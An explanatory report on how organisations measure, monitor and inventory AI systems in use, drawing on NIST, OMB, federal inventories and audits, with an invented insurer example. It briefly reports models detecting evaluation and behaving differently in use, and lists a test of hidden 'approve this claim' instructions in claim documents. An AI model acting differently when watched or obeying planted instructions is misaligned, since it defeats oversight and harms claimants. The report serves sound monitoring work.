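# How organisations measure and track the risks of AI systems in use, and where the measurement is missing

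## What it means to measure and track an AI risk

An AI system is a model plus the software, data, instructions and people that put it to use. Measuring one of its risks means gathering evidence about how often something goes wrong, in what way and with what consequences. Tracking the risk means repeating the measurement to see whether the risk is growing. Much of this falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, whether it built or bought the system.

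In this invented example, a home insurer has bought an AI claims assistant. The assistant reads the claim form, photographs and repair estimate, summarises the case and recommends that the insurer pay, refuse or investigate. A human claims handler makes the decision, and the assistant then drafts the letter to the customer. One risk is that the assistant recommends refusing claims that the policy covers. If the handler follows such a recommendation and the customer goes unpaid, that is an incident, meaning an event in which the system caused or contributed to harm. If the handler spots the mistake before the claim is refused, it is a near miss.

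### Governance, evaluation and monitoring

Governance settles who decides about a system and under what rules, while measurement concerns what someone observes, how often, and against what standard. Our insurer might have a policy that a handler must approve every refusal, a committee that approves new systems, and an officer who answers for them. It could have all three and still not know how many valid claims it refused last quarter on the assistant's recommendation, out of how many that anyone checked. The reverse also happens, and an analyst may notice that wrong refusals have doubled but have no authority to do anything about it.

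The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps the two apart in its framework for bank examiners. There the OCC (2026) gives governance and accountability one component, performance monitoring another and testing a third. (The document speaks of "Super Intelligence". A White House order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of AI, as Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports.)

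Measurement divides mainly into evaluation before use and monitoring in use. An evaluation is a planned test with a stated measure and a stated set of cases. The insurer could take 500 of last year's claims, have senior handlers settle the correct outcome of each, and compare the assistant's recommendations with those outcomes, which are called the ground truth. If the assistant recommends refusing 2% of the valid claims, that figure applies to those claims and that version of the product. It may no longer hold if a stormy winter brings kinds of damage that were rare in the sample, or if the insurer rewrites its policy so that the right answer to an old question changes. Both are examples of drift, a change in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer.

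*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons besides drift to keep measuring an AI system once it is in use. Developers run most evaluations in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. The insurer still needs the first test to decide whether to switch the assistant on at all, and later results mean little without a starting figure to compare them with.

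Monitoring is repeated measurement after the system has gone into use. Each week the insurer might draw a random sample of the assistant's recommended refusals and have a senior handler judge each claim afresh. The share of recommendations the handler finds wrong is an indicator, a quantity measured regularly to show whether a particular risk is rising or falling. If the insurer has decided that the head of claims must suspend refusal recommendations when that share reaches 4%, then 4% is the threshold. Without a threshold, the indicator can rise for months and nobody may act, because each person expects someone else to raise the problem.

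### The four functions of NIST's framework

Much of the vocabulary for measuring and tracking AI risk comes from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary framework released in January 2023 that NIST is now revising. According to a notice at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House has asked for the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The wording below is from the 2023 version.

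In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what an organisation should achieve, the work falls under four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles, training and accountability. The insurer names who answers for the claims assistant and decides how much risk it will accept.
- Map establishes the context and identifies what could go wrong. The insurer writes down what the assistant is for, whom it affects and how a wrong refusal would come about.
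- Measure covers the testing, assessment and monitoring of the risks that Map has turned up.
- Manage turns the results into decisions about which risks to reduce, accept, avoid or pass to someone else, and about when to switch a system off.

Govern applies across the other three functions, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST says the four functions are not a checklist and need not be carried out in order. A risk register draws on all four. It lists each identified risk with its owner, status and planned treatment.

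Several tasks that a layperson would call measurement fall outside the Measure function. The inventory, an organisation's list of the AI systems it uses, belongs to Govern. Plans for monitoring after deployment belong to Manage, although monitoring itself appears under Measure. If an insurer assigns Measure to its data scientists and the other functions to its lawyers, each group may therefore believe that the other keeps the inventory.

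### The four parts of Measure

NIST divides Measure into four categories, which contain 22 more specific outcomes. The first category is the choice of methods and metrics. An organisation starts with its most significant risks and documents those it will not or cannot measure. It also brings in assessors who did not build the system. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, adds that an organisation should define acceptable limits for performance and say what happens when the system exceeds them, which amounts to setting a threshold.

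The second category, evaluation, is the largest, with 13 of the 22 outcomes. It covers validity, safety, security, privacy, fairness and more, and includes the requirement to test under conditions like those of actual use. One of the 13 is monitoring the system's behaviour in production.

Measure 4, the last category, covers whether the measurements detect what matters in the setting where the system is used. NIST wants domain experts and users to help interpret the results. The Playbook suggests measuring how often people override the system, among other things. If the insurer's weekly check finds almost no wrong refusals while handlers overturn one recommendation in ten, the check is probably covering the wrong claims or measuring the wrong thing.

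### Tracking a risk over time

The third category asks for mechanisms that track identified risks over time, and it has three outcomes.

Under Measure 3.1, an organisation has the methods, people and documentation to identify and track risks regularly, including unforeseen ones, based on how the system performs in use. A monitoring dashboard would not meet this measure if nobody were assigned to read it. The Playbook first suggests comparing the system's risks with those of simpler models and of human performance. Handlers at the insurer also wrongly refused some claims before the assistant was introduced, and without that earlier error rate nobody can tell whether 2% is an improvement. NIST also suggests comparing user complaints with the organisation's internal figures, and timing how long staff take to respond to errors.

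Measure 3.2 deals with risks that available techniques capture poorly or that have no metric yet. The insurer might worry, for example, that the fluent, final tone of the assistant's letters discourages people with valid claims from pursuing them. Someone who gives up leaves no wrong decision in the files, so reviewing the weekly sample will never reveal the problem. For such cases, NIST suggests giving people ways to contest faulty outputs, rewarding outsiders who find faults (bug bounties), doing research with users, and engaging directly with the people affected. It also asks the organisation to name who is responsible for tracking the risk, and to document how often the problem occurs and how severe it is when setting priorities. The insurer could have its head of complaints telephone thirty people a month whose claims lapsed after a letter, and note how many gave up because of it and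 what they lost. Thirty calls are too few to give a precise rate, but they could well show that a problem nobody had heard of in March came up six times in June, which would justify paying for a better measure.

An organisation that does not track a risk because it cannot measure it usually has a blank in its risk register, which is easy to misread. NIST points out in its AI Risk Management Framework that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the system poses a high risk or a low one. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the framework mainly for developers of large models, includes tracking important identified risks "even if they cannot yet be measured" among its minimum steps. The same reasoning applies to deployers, who encounter many of the harms first.

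Measure 3.3 adds channels for users and affected people to report problems and appeal against outcomes, with the results feeding into the system's evaluation. Under the Playbook, the insurer would count appeals by type and result, and measure how many people know they can give feedback. The second measurement is easy to skip, but it helps explain changes in the first. If appeals fall from forty a month to twenty, the assistant may have improved, or fewer people may know how to appeal because a redesigned letter moved the address to the third page.

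Measure 3 is detailed but specifies no interval, sample size or limit value. The required frequency is only "regularly", so an insurer that reads its complaints file once a year could argue that it complies. NIST had reason to leave this open, because a claims assistant and a spam filter need different schedules. But an organisation's statement that it follows the framework is therefore little evidence of how often anyone checks its AI systems.

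### What monitoring covers

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., 2026) defines the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is "put into at least partial working operation in production or application", so a pilot with five handlers counts. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, "potentially 'continuous'". This is broader than the ordinary sense of the word, because a single field study would qualify even though it cannot show a trend. The definition covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes matters such as the effect of AI on employment.

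They sort monitoring into six categories. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Category | Question | What the insurer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled refusal recommendations that a senior handler finds wrong |
| Operations | Is the service consistently available? | Minutes of outage, and time taken to process a claim |
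| Human factors | How do people and the system work together, and is the output clear and good? | How often handlers overrule a recommendation, and how long they spend before accepting one |
| Security | Can attackers manipulate or misuse it? | Share of test claims with hidden instructions ("approve this claim") that the assistant obeys |
| Compliance | Does it meet the applicable laws, standards and guidelines? | Share of refusal letters that give the reasons the rules require |
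| Large-scale impacts | Does it have wide downstream effects, good or bad? | Gap in payment rates between richer and poorer districts for similar damage, across all claims |

The six categories came from a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They reflect what specialists talk about when they discuss monitoring, but they aren't evidence that anyone monitors all six. Workshop participants named obstacles ranging from missing ground truth to cost.

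Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. A handler who accepts every recommendation within four seconds is a human-factors finding, but it also means that human review is no longer catching the errors that the functionality figures measure. Separating the categories is useful because it shows how little can be concluded from one good result. The assistant could run all year without an outage and answer every claim in seconds while still refusing the wrong people.

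### Coverage

Coverage is the share of systems, risks or uses that a given kind of measurement reaches. An organisation can compute several coverage figures, and they can differ widely. In the following invented example, an organisation has 100 AI systems in use, and each group in the table is part of the group above it.

| Link in the chain | Systems | Share of all systems | Share of the link before |
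|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 100 | 100% | – |
| Listed in the inventory | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| Tested on local work | 40 | 40% | 57% |
| Monitored | 25 | 25% | 63% |
| Monitored, with a threshold that triggers action | 10 | 10% | 40% |

This organisation can truthfully report either 70% or 10% coverage, because it has a record of 70% of its systems, but a bad result obliges a person to act in only 10% of them. If its annual report says "our AI oversight covers 70% of systems", most readers will think that 70% of systems have something like the second kind of oversight.

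The choice of denominator can make the result look even better. The total of 100 is known here only because the example is invented. A real organisation does not know how many systems are missing from its inventory, so it will tend to divide by the 70 it has listed. The share with a threshold then rises from 10% to 14%, and the 30 unlisted systems, which nobody is testing or monitoring, are left out of the calculation.

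Counting systems also gives each one equal weight. The 10% figure understates how much the organisation watches if the ten systems with thresholds handle most of the decisions that affect customers, and overstates it if they are internal search tools. Nor does the count show how many risks are measured for each system. An insurer that logs only its claims assistant's outages can count the assistant among the 25 monitored systems, although it measures just one of the six risk categories and doesn't know how many valid claims the assistant refuses.

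## How many organisations measure and track their AI systems

Figures for that chain of coverage are patchy. Company surveys, corporate disclosures, government inventories and a handful of audits each cover one or two links, and they rarely measure the same thing. They still show that organisations have AI policies and responsible officers more often than they have monitoring, and that many run systems whose performance they cannot describe. Dutch government bodies said they could not describe the performance of 35% of the AI systems they had in use. The evidence does not support a single rate of monitoring for either business or the US government. The two figures that people are most likely to quote as such a rate, 48% of organisations and 9% of high-impact federal uses, both measure something narrower.

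### Surveys and company disclosures

In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), the survey closest to this question, 75% of respondents said their organisation had a policy on the use of AI, and 48% said it monitored its AI systems in production. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) instead reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation dataset of what companies disclose about AI.

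| | Gradient Flow | Fowler |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 351 people, recruited online; much of the analysis uses the 316 whose organisations had an active interest in generative AI | 1,000 companies in 13 sectors |
| Date | February to May 2025 | Published February 2026 |
| Sponsor | Pacific AI, which sells AI governance tools | Thomson Reuters Foundation, using a UNESCO standard on AI ethics |
| Question on structure | Whether the organisation has an AI usage policy, and whether it has a role or office for AI governance | Whether the company discloses an AI strategy or guidelines, and who oversees them |
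| Result | 75% have a policy, 59% a role or office | 48% have a strategy or guidelines; 76% of those report oversight by management |
| Question on measurement | Which governance practices the organisation has adopted, with monitoring in production as one of them | None on monitoring |
| Result | 48% monitor | No figure |

The gap of 27 percentage points is too large to be due to chance alone in a sample of this size, but the sample isn't random. Gradient Flow found respondents through its own newsletter, Pacific AI's newsletter, industry partners and online advertising. Readers of a governance vendor's newsletter probably work at organisations that care more than most about governance, so the 75% and 48% figures may both be too high. The gap between them is more reliable, because largely the same people answered both questions. However, Pacific AI sells governance tools and benefits when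 a survey finds a gap, and respondents didn't have to provide evidence for their answers.

It is also unclear what the 48% said yes to, because Gradient Flow does not print the exact question. The report's list of key findings mentions monitoring for accuracy, drift and misuse, but the body mentions only monitoring AI systems in production. If respondents saw the shorter version, the insurer from the earlier example could have answered yes because it keeps an outage log.

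Only 30% of the organisations had put generative AI into production, so at least one respondent in seven reported monitoring without having any in production. Some of these respondents may have been thinking of older predictive models, and others of a pilot or a plan.

Answers on monitoring also depended on the respondent's role. Among technical leaders, such as directors and engineering managers, 55% said their organisation monitored its systems, which implies about 43% among everyone else. The two groups barely differed on whether a policy existed. This may be because any employee can see a policy, but only the people close to a system know whether someone is measuring it. Technical leaders also have more reason to speak well of work they are responsible for.

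The survey's figure for small firms is unusable because Gradient Flow gives the share that monitor as 9% in the key findings and 29% near the end. Both are compatible with the overall 48%, since medium-sized and large firms would have to average about 67% if the small-firm figure is 9%, and about 58% if it is 29%. The sample has roughly a hundred small firms, so the number that monitor could be nine or ten, or about thirty.

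In the Thomson Reuters Foundation data, 48% of companies disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Of those, 76% reported management oversight, which is about 36% of all the companies. Fowler describes a gap between policy and practice, but "practice" includes giving employees access to the AI policy or having them acknowledge it, which 41% of the companies with a strategy did. A company could do that for all its staff without checking any of its AI systems' outputs. Companies may also do more than they publish, so the data gives a rough idea of how many publicise their AI governance but almost no indication of how many measure anything.

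A more recent survey by the professional services firm EY (2026) found that senior AI executives were deploying AI and autonomous systems faster than they were building processes and controls. EY sells risk consulting, so it has an interest similar to Pacific AI's. The finding also doesn't show how much these companies measure, since a company whose controls lag behind its deployments could be measuring a lot or nothing.

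### The US federal inventory

Most US federal agencies have to publish a yearly list of their uses of AI, and for the riskier uses they also answer questions about safeguards. These lists improve on a survey because each answer is about a particular use and comes from a named agency. They don't cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. They also count uses rather than systems, so one tool used in three offices may appear three times.

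The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Its 2025 memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually cited by its number, M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights or safety. The memorandum also requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, reported that most agencies gave these officers the job of tracking high-impact uses.

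M-25-21 also lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document them for each use or safely stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt, and a chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tallies agencies' answers from OMB's combined file for 2025, which lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact.

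| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce risks | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects and costs, obtain an independent review, and have someone sign for the risk | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
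| Ongoing monitoring | Test and periodically review the AI, where feasible, for harm to performance, security or rights | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and able to intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
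| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use the comments in decisions | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

The counts for human oversight refer to the fail-safe, the only part of that practice with its own question in the inventory.

Agencies reported established monitoring for 9% of the high-impact uses and monitoring in progress for another 20%. They gave no answer for 71.5%. The number of blanks is nearly the same for every question, so agencies evidently skipped the whole set for some 317 uses, and the missing answers are weak evidence that those systems go unmonitored. Among the 127 uses with an answer, monitoring was established for 40 (31%) and in progress for the other 87.

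Many of the blanks were also allowed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes the risk questions compulsory only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. AI Analytics does not split the 445 by stage of deployment, but FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives enough detail for a rough estimate for two departments. Veterans Affairs had 215 high-impact uses, about 94 of them deployed before April 2026. Energy had 29, two of them deployed. If both departments left the questions blank for all their other high-impact uses, those uses account for roughly 150 of the 318 blanks, or nearly half.

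Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at deployed high-impact uses. More than 85% of them lacked some of the required information about risk measures. This figure covers the whole set of questions, so a use is included if even one answer is missing, and Brookings counts "in process" as missing if the AI is already in use. A diagnostic tool with well-established monitoring but an unfinished appeals process would therefore be included. Agencies also began publishing their original inventories in January 2026, when they still had some weeks to complete the risk measures.

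The "established" answers also need some discounting. The inventory's question, the only federal one about monitoring, is whether there is "a process to conduct ongoing monitoring". An agency can truthfully say yes if it has a written procedure and no results. It does not have to report how often anyone measures, what the latest measurement was, or what result would make someone act. M-25-21 requires a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, but lets each agency set that level. The 9% could therefore be too high as a measure of actual monitoring, even though the blanks make it too low as a measure of procedures.

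Basic counts of US federal AI use have been unreliable for years. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the fiscal 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. For 2025, Brookings counts 41 reporting agencies and 69% annual growth in AI use cases, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 56 agencies and 105% growth.

### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

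FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and compared the replies with the agencies' published inventories. The table combines FedScoop's findings with AI Analytics' counts.

| Agency | High-impact uses in the combined 2025 inventory | Position around 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | Reported compliance; answered the risk questions for 90 deployed uses and took four others out of deployment |
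| Justice | 114 | No updated inventory and no reply |
| Homeland Security | 55 | No updated inventory and no reply |
| Energy | 29 | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| State | 3 | Retired one use; the other two met some requirements, with no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2 | Relabelled one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
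| Health and Human Services | 2 | No updated inventory and no reply |
| NASA | 1 | Reported that safeguards were in place, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| Labor | Risk levels not given | Reported compliance; listed one high-impact use in April |

Veterans Affairs and Labor are the only two in the table that reported compliance and had no visible gap in their inventories, though this rests on their own reporting. The three departments that published nothing and did not reply have 171 of the 445 high-impact uses (38%). They may have done the work without publishing it, but Justice was far from finished some months earlier, according to Hansen in *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, which included biometric matching and vehicle tracking, and monitoring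 was still in progress.

The 9% is a poor guide to how things stood after the deadline. Veterans Affairs answered the risk questions for 90 deployed uses, but the combined file shows established monitoring for only 40 uses across the whole government. Either the file, which OMB last updated on 14 April, missed the department's new answers, or the department listed monitoring as unfinished for many of the 90. The first seems more likely. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on federal AI policy under President Biden, as saying that the department's entries in the 2025 publication lacked the detail on risk management that they had a year before.

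Some agencies kept revising their inventories. The web page for EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists files from 7 April and 4 May. Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had now answered most of the risk questions and had retired four uses, including a score that immigration officers had used since 2019 to rate how likely a person was to abscond.

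Other changes made the record harder to interpret. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted its risk answers, which had all read "in progress". The agency gave no reason. It also disclosed that it had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

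The translation tool example casts doubt on any figure that depends on the stage of deployment, including Brookings' 85%. When an agency lists a working system as not yet deployed, the system drops out of the denominator and its blank answers look legitimate. Relabelling also removes uses from the count. The 445 excludes 110 uses that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

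### What auditors found

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the work of the Dutch central government, asked 70 government organisations about each of their AI systems, including whether the system lived up to expectations. This is a better question than whether monitoring exists, because nobody can answer it from a policy document.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations about their AI systems, and all of them replied. They listed 433 systems, including experiments and systems they had stopped using. Of these, 120 were in use. For 42 of those 120 (35%), the organisation did not know whether the system performed as expected. According to the Court, one possible reason is that nobody had set goals beforehand.

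The auditors' study was a survey. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the full Dutch version, states that the court did not check the answers for accuracy or completeness. The survey is still the best count available, because every organisation answered, including any with something to hide, and the court has no commercial interest in the result. The true share is more likely to be above 35% than below it. Organisations have reason not to admit that they don't know how their own systems perform, and an official who answered "as expected" may have relied only on the absence of complaints, not on test results.

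Whether organisations knew how well a system was performing varied a lot with its status. They did not know for 72% of their ongoing experiments, which is unsurprising, since an experiment is supposed to find that out. The figure was only 17% for terminated systems, most of which were experiments, probably because someone had to assess how they were performing to decide whether to continue. A system in everyday use can run for years without anyone having to make that decision.

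The court also asked whether organisations had assessed the risks of each system in use or under trial. They had done so for 132 of 287 systems and had not for 81, while the answer was unknown for the remaining 74. A third of the systems that organisations themselves classed as high-risk had no risk assessment. Tracking a risk starts with identifying it, so organisations may not yet have had any identified risks to track for many of these systems.

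Audits that look inside systems are rarer and much smaller. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* describes how the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, using a framework that covers governance, privacy, data and models, and general IT controls. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the court recommends, among other things, that ministers check for bias. Nine algorithms are too few to give a rate for the government as a whole, and the framework covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning, so the result is limited evidence about AI monitoring specifically.

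The Australian National Audit Office's February 2025 audit of Australia's tax office is the best detailed account of an organisation with plenty of formal governance but little measurement. The tax office had adopted an automation and AI strategy in 2022 and a policy on public generative AI tools in 2023. It had a data ethics framework and several governance bodies. In May 2024 it was running 43 AI models that it had built itself.

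The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring or reporting for the 14 models that the tax office had built and put into use between July 2023 and May 2024. They found some monitoring of the models it used for work-related expense claims, but the regular reports on those models gave no baseline, so readers could not tell what difference the models had made. For 74% of the models in production, the tax office had not completed the ethics assessment that its own framework required.

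This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the auditors looked for records. They could have missed informal checks that nobody recorded, but such checks cannot show whether a risk is growing. One tax office does not represent organisations in general. The office accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations and was already working on a common approach to monitoring its models, which it planned to introduce by December 2026.

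## Knowing which AI systems are in use and which need close measurement

All of these coverage figures depend on somebody's list of AI systems, and on the risk labels used to decide which of those systems need measuring. Nobody schedules a test for a system that is missing from the list, and the rules may not require one for a system labelled low-risk.

### Finding the systems

Most organisations start by asking their staff which AI systems they use. This takes little effort, and the organisation can then check the answers against records that don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

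| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff declarations | Each department answers a regular call for the AI systems it uses or plans to use | Systems whose users don't think of them as AI, or would rather not mention |
| Purchasing records | Someone searches contracts and invoices for AI suppliers and AI terms, then questions the contract owners | Free tools, and products whose contracts never mention AI |
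| Network logs | IT staff compare the web addresses that work devices contact with a list of known AI services | Personal devices, and AI inside existing software that uses the same address as before |
| Code scans | Engineers search the organisation's own software for machine-learning libraries and calls to outside models | Products bought ready-made |

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found gaps in an AI inventory that relied on declarations. Under IRS policy, all AI belonged in the internal inventory, but the agency's calls for entries did not mention contracted tools or law enforcement. Its criminal investigators left out several contracted tools that gather online information to build cases. The IRS also used the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometrics, and officials said they had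 not known that ID.me was using AI.

The IRS had tried some keyword searches of its contracts, but thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. Procurement officials objected that contracts describe the result the agency wants, often without describing the technology. The objection is fair, since a search for "AI" could miss a case like ID.me. But an official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible, and GAO suggested that the procurement office and the AI governance team choose the search terms together. Searching for functions that now usually involve AI, such as identity verification or transcription, would also help.

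### What an entry holds, and how it goes out of date

An entry must include the details someone planning a test needs to decide what to test: the system's purpose and output, its owner, its supplier and model version, the people it affects, its stage of use, and its risk label with the reason for it. OMB's form for federal agencies covers much of this, as well as the data behind the system and any demographic variables the model uses. It has no field for the model version, the latest test result or the date someone last confirmed the entry.

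It isn't always obvious how much one entry should cover. The IRS had a single entry for a tool that originally selected tax returns for research audits and now also selects them for risk-based audits in two other units. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry its own risks. The IRS disagreed, saying the uses had a similar goal. GAO's approach is better for measurement, because a good test result on one group of taxpayers is weak evidence of how the tool performs on another.

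To keep the list current, the IRS required owners to add a system as soon as work on it began, and to update the entry every year and after important changes. But 43 uses that had begun before August 2022 were not added to the internal list until 2023 or later. A tool for spotting possible insider threats, begun in November 2022, was not added until June 2025. In early 2025 the agency suspended its quality reviews of entries because it had lost staff, and its AI governance team accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. The team preferred a partial entry to none, which is defensible because a name and a contact are enough to start asking questions. But GAO found faults in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, so nobody could later check whether those systems had achieved what was intended.

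The early federal inventories had similar faults. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 agency inventories for fiscal 2022, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen had incomplete or inaccurate data, and some of those left out required details such as the life-cycle stage. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. In 2024 GAO still found gaps in the newer inventories of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs.

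Since then, OMB has tightened the instructions and now publishes a combined file, and the number of listed uses has tripled. Some of that growth comes from more complete reporting. NASA went from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, and told FedScoop that the main cause was a change in what it reported. Other agencies have barely started. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory in March 2026, and its officials told GAO that missing documentation and staff turnover prevented them from determining why there had been no earlier ones. The figure of 15 out of 20 is therefore out of date, but the audits of the IRS and SBA cover only one agency each, so they don't provide a new rate.

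An inventory should also record what has been removed from it. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use. The 2025 instructions require a retired use to appear for only one more year. OMB also lets agencies remove identification numbers from their public lists, which makes it harder to follow a system whose name has changed. FedScoop noted that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. An outsider cannot tell from the lists alone whether the FBI stopped using it, renamed the entry or decided that it fell outside the rules.

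### What escapes the list

Suppose one of our insurer's claims handlers pastes a repair estimate into a personal chatbot account on her own phone. This leaves no invoice and no record in the company's network logs. She might mention it in an anonymous survey, or to a manager who has promised not to punish anyone, but probably not in a formal declaration.

Suppliers can also add AI to software that the organisation already uses. For example, a supplier might add automatic summaries to the document program the insurer has used for years, while the contract and the web address stay the same. To catch this, the insurer needs a contract clause that requires suppliers to announce new AI features, and it needs someone to read the announcements.

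Agents that employees build for themselves are even harder to track, because the inventory may list the platform but not the agents built on it. For example, an inventory can have a single entry for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, even if one employee has used it to build an agent that books rooms and another has built one that sorts complaints by urgency. The insurer would have to get a list of agents from the platform's administrator and classify each by what it does.

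The federal rules deliberately don't require agencies to list every use of AI individually. OMB names 20 common uses of commercial AI that agencies may report in bulk, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and generating code. This is sensible because listing every instance would be impractical. But agencies must report any high-impact use individually, and a summary becomes high-impact if an official decides someone's case from it without opening the file. Agencies therefore have to check how people use a tool before they can know whether to report it individually or in bulk.

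### Estimating what the list misses

An auditor who finds AI systems missing from an organisation's list knows that the list is incomplete, but not how many systems are missing. That number can be estimated from the overlap between two independent sources. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag and release a first catch, then check what share of a second catch is tagged.

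Say the insurer's register lists 80 AI systems. An analyst finds 60 systems in the network logs, and 40 of those are also in the register. The register therefore contains two thirds of the systems in the logs. If the logs are a fair sample of all the insurer's systems, the register contains two thirds of those as well, and 80 is two thirds of 120:

estimated total = (in register × in logs) / in both = 80 × 60 / 40 = 120

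The register's coverage is then 80 out of 120, or about 67%.

| | In the logs | Not in the logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not in the register | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The insurer has seen 100 different systems. The other 20 are an inference, and it depends on these assumptions:

- Both sources cover the same period and count the same kind of thing. If the logs are from January and the register from June, a system retired in March looks like an omission.
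- Every item in either source really is an AI system in use.
- The analyst matches the two lists correctly. If she overlooks ten matches because the register uses nicknames and the logs show suppliers' addresses, the overlap falls to 30 and the estimate rises to 160.
- The sources are independent, so that a system's presence in the register makes it neither more nor less likely to appear in the logs.

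The assumption most likely to fail is independence, which means that a system is equally likely to appear in the logs whether or not it is registered. Half of the registered systems (40 of 80) appeared in the logs, so the estimate assumes that half of the unregistered ones did too. The table shows how the estimate changes if that share was different.

| Share of unregistered systems that the logs caught | Unregistered systems | Total | Register's coverage |
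|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 60 | 140 | 57% |
| Half (independence) | 40 | 120 | 67% |
| Two thirds | 30 | 110 | 73% |

In most organisations the one-third row is closer to the truth. A system with hundreds of users generates a lot of traffic and also tends to get registered, while a tool with two users appears in neither the logs nor the register. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the register looks more complete than it is. The same happens if the IT department used the logs to build the register. If the two sources cover different kinds of tools, for example because the register comes from purchasing records and the logs mostly pick up free web tools, the overlap is too small and the estimated total too large.

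The estimate is also uncertain because the numbers are small. Even if every assumption holds, a standard 95% interval runs from about 105 to 134 systems, which puts coverage between 60% and 76%. The estimate of 120 also excludes the chatbot on the claims handler's phone, which cannot appear in either source. The insurer would do well to treat 67% as optimistic. It can add a third source, such as a staff survey, to check whether the first two overlap suspiciously often. It can also start immediately on the 20 systems that are in the logs but not in the register, because it already knows where to find them.

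### The label that decides whether anyone must measure

Even with a complete list of their AI systems, organisations would have too many to measure closely, so they sort them by risk. In the US government, OMB requires its minimum practices, including testing and monitoring, only for AI labelled high-impact.

An agency first checks whether the use falls into one of 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, hiring and benefit fraud detection. It then assesses whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. If an official concludes that it is not, they document this and notify the chief AI officer, who can reopen the question. OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision.

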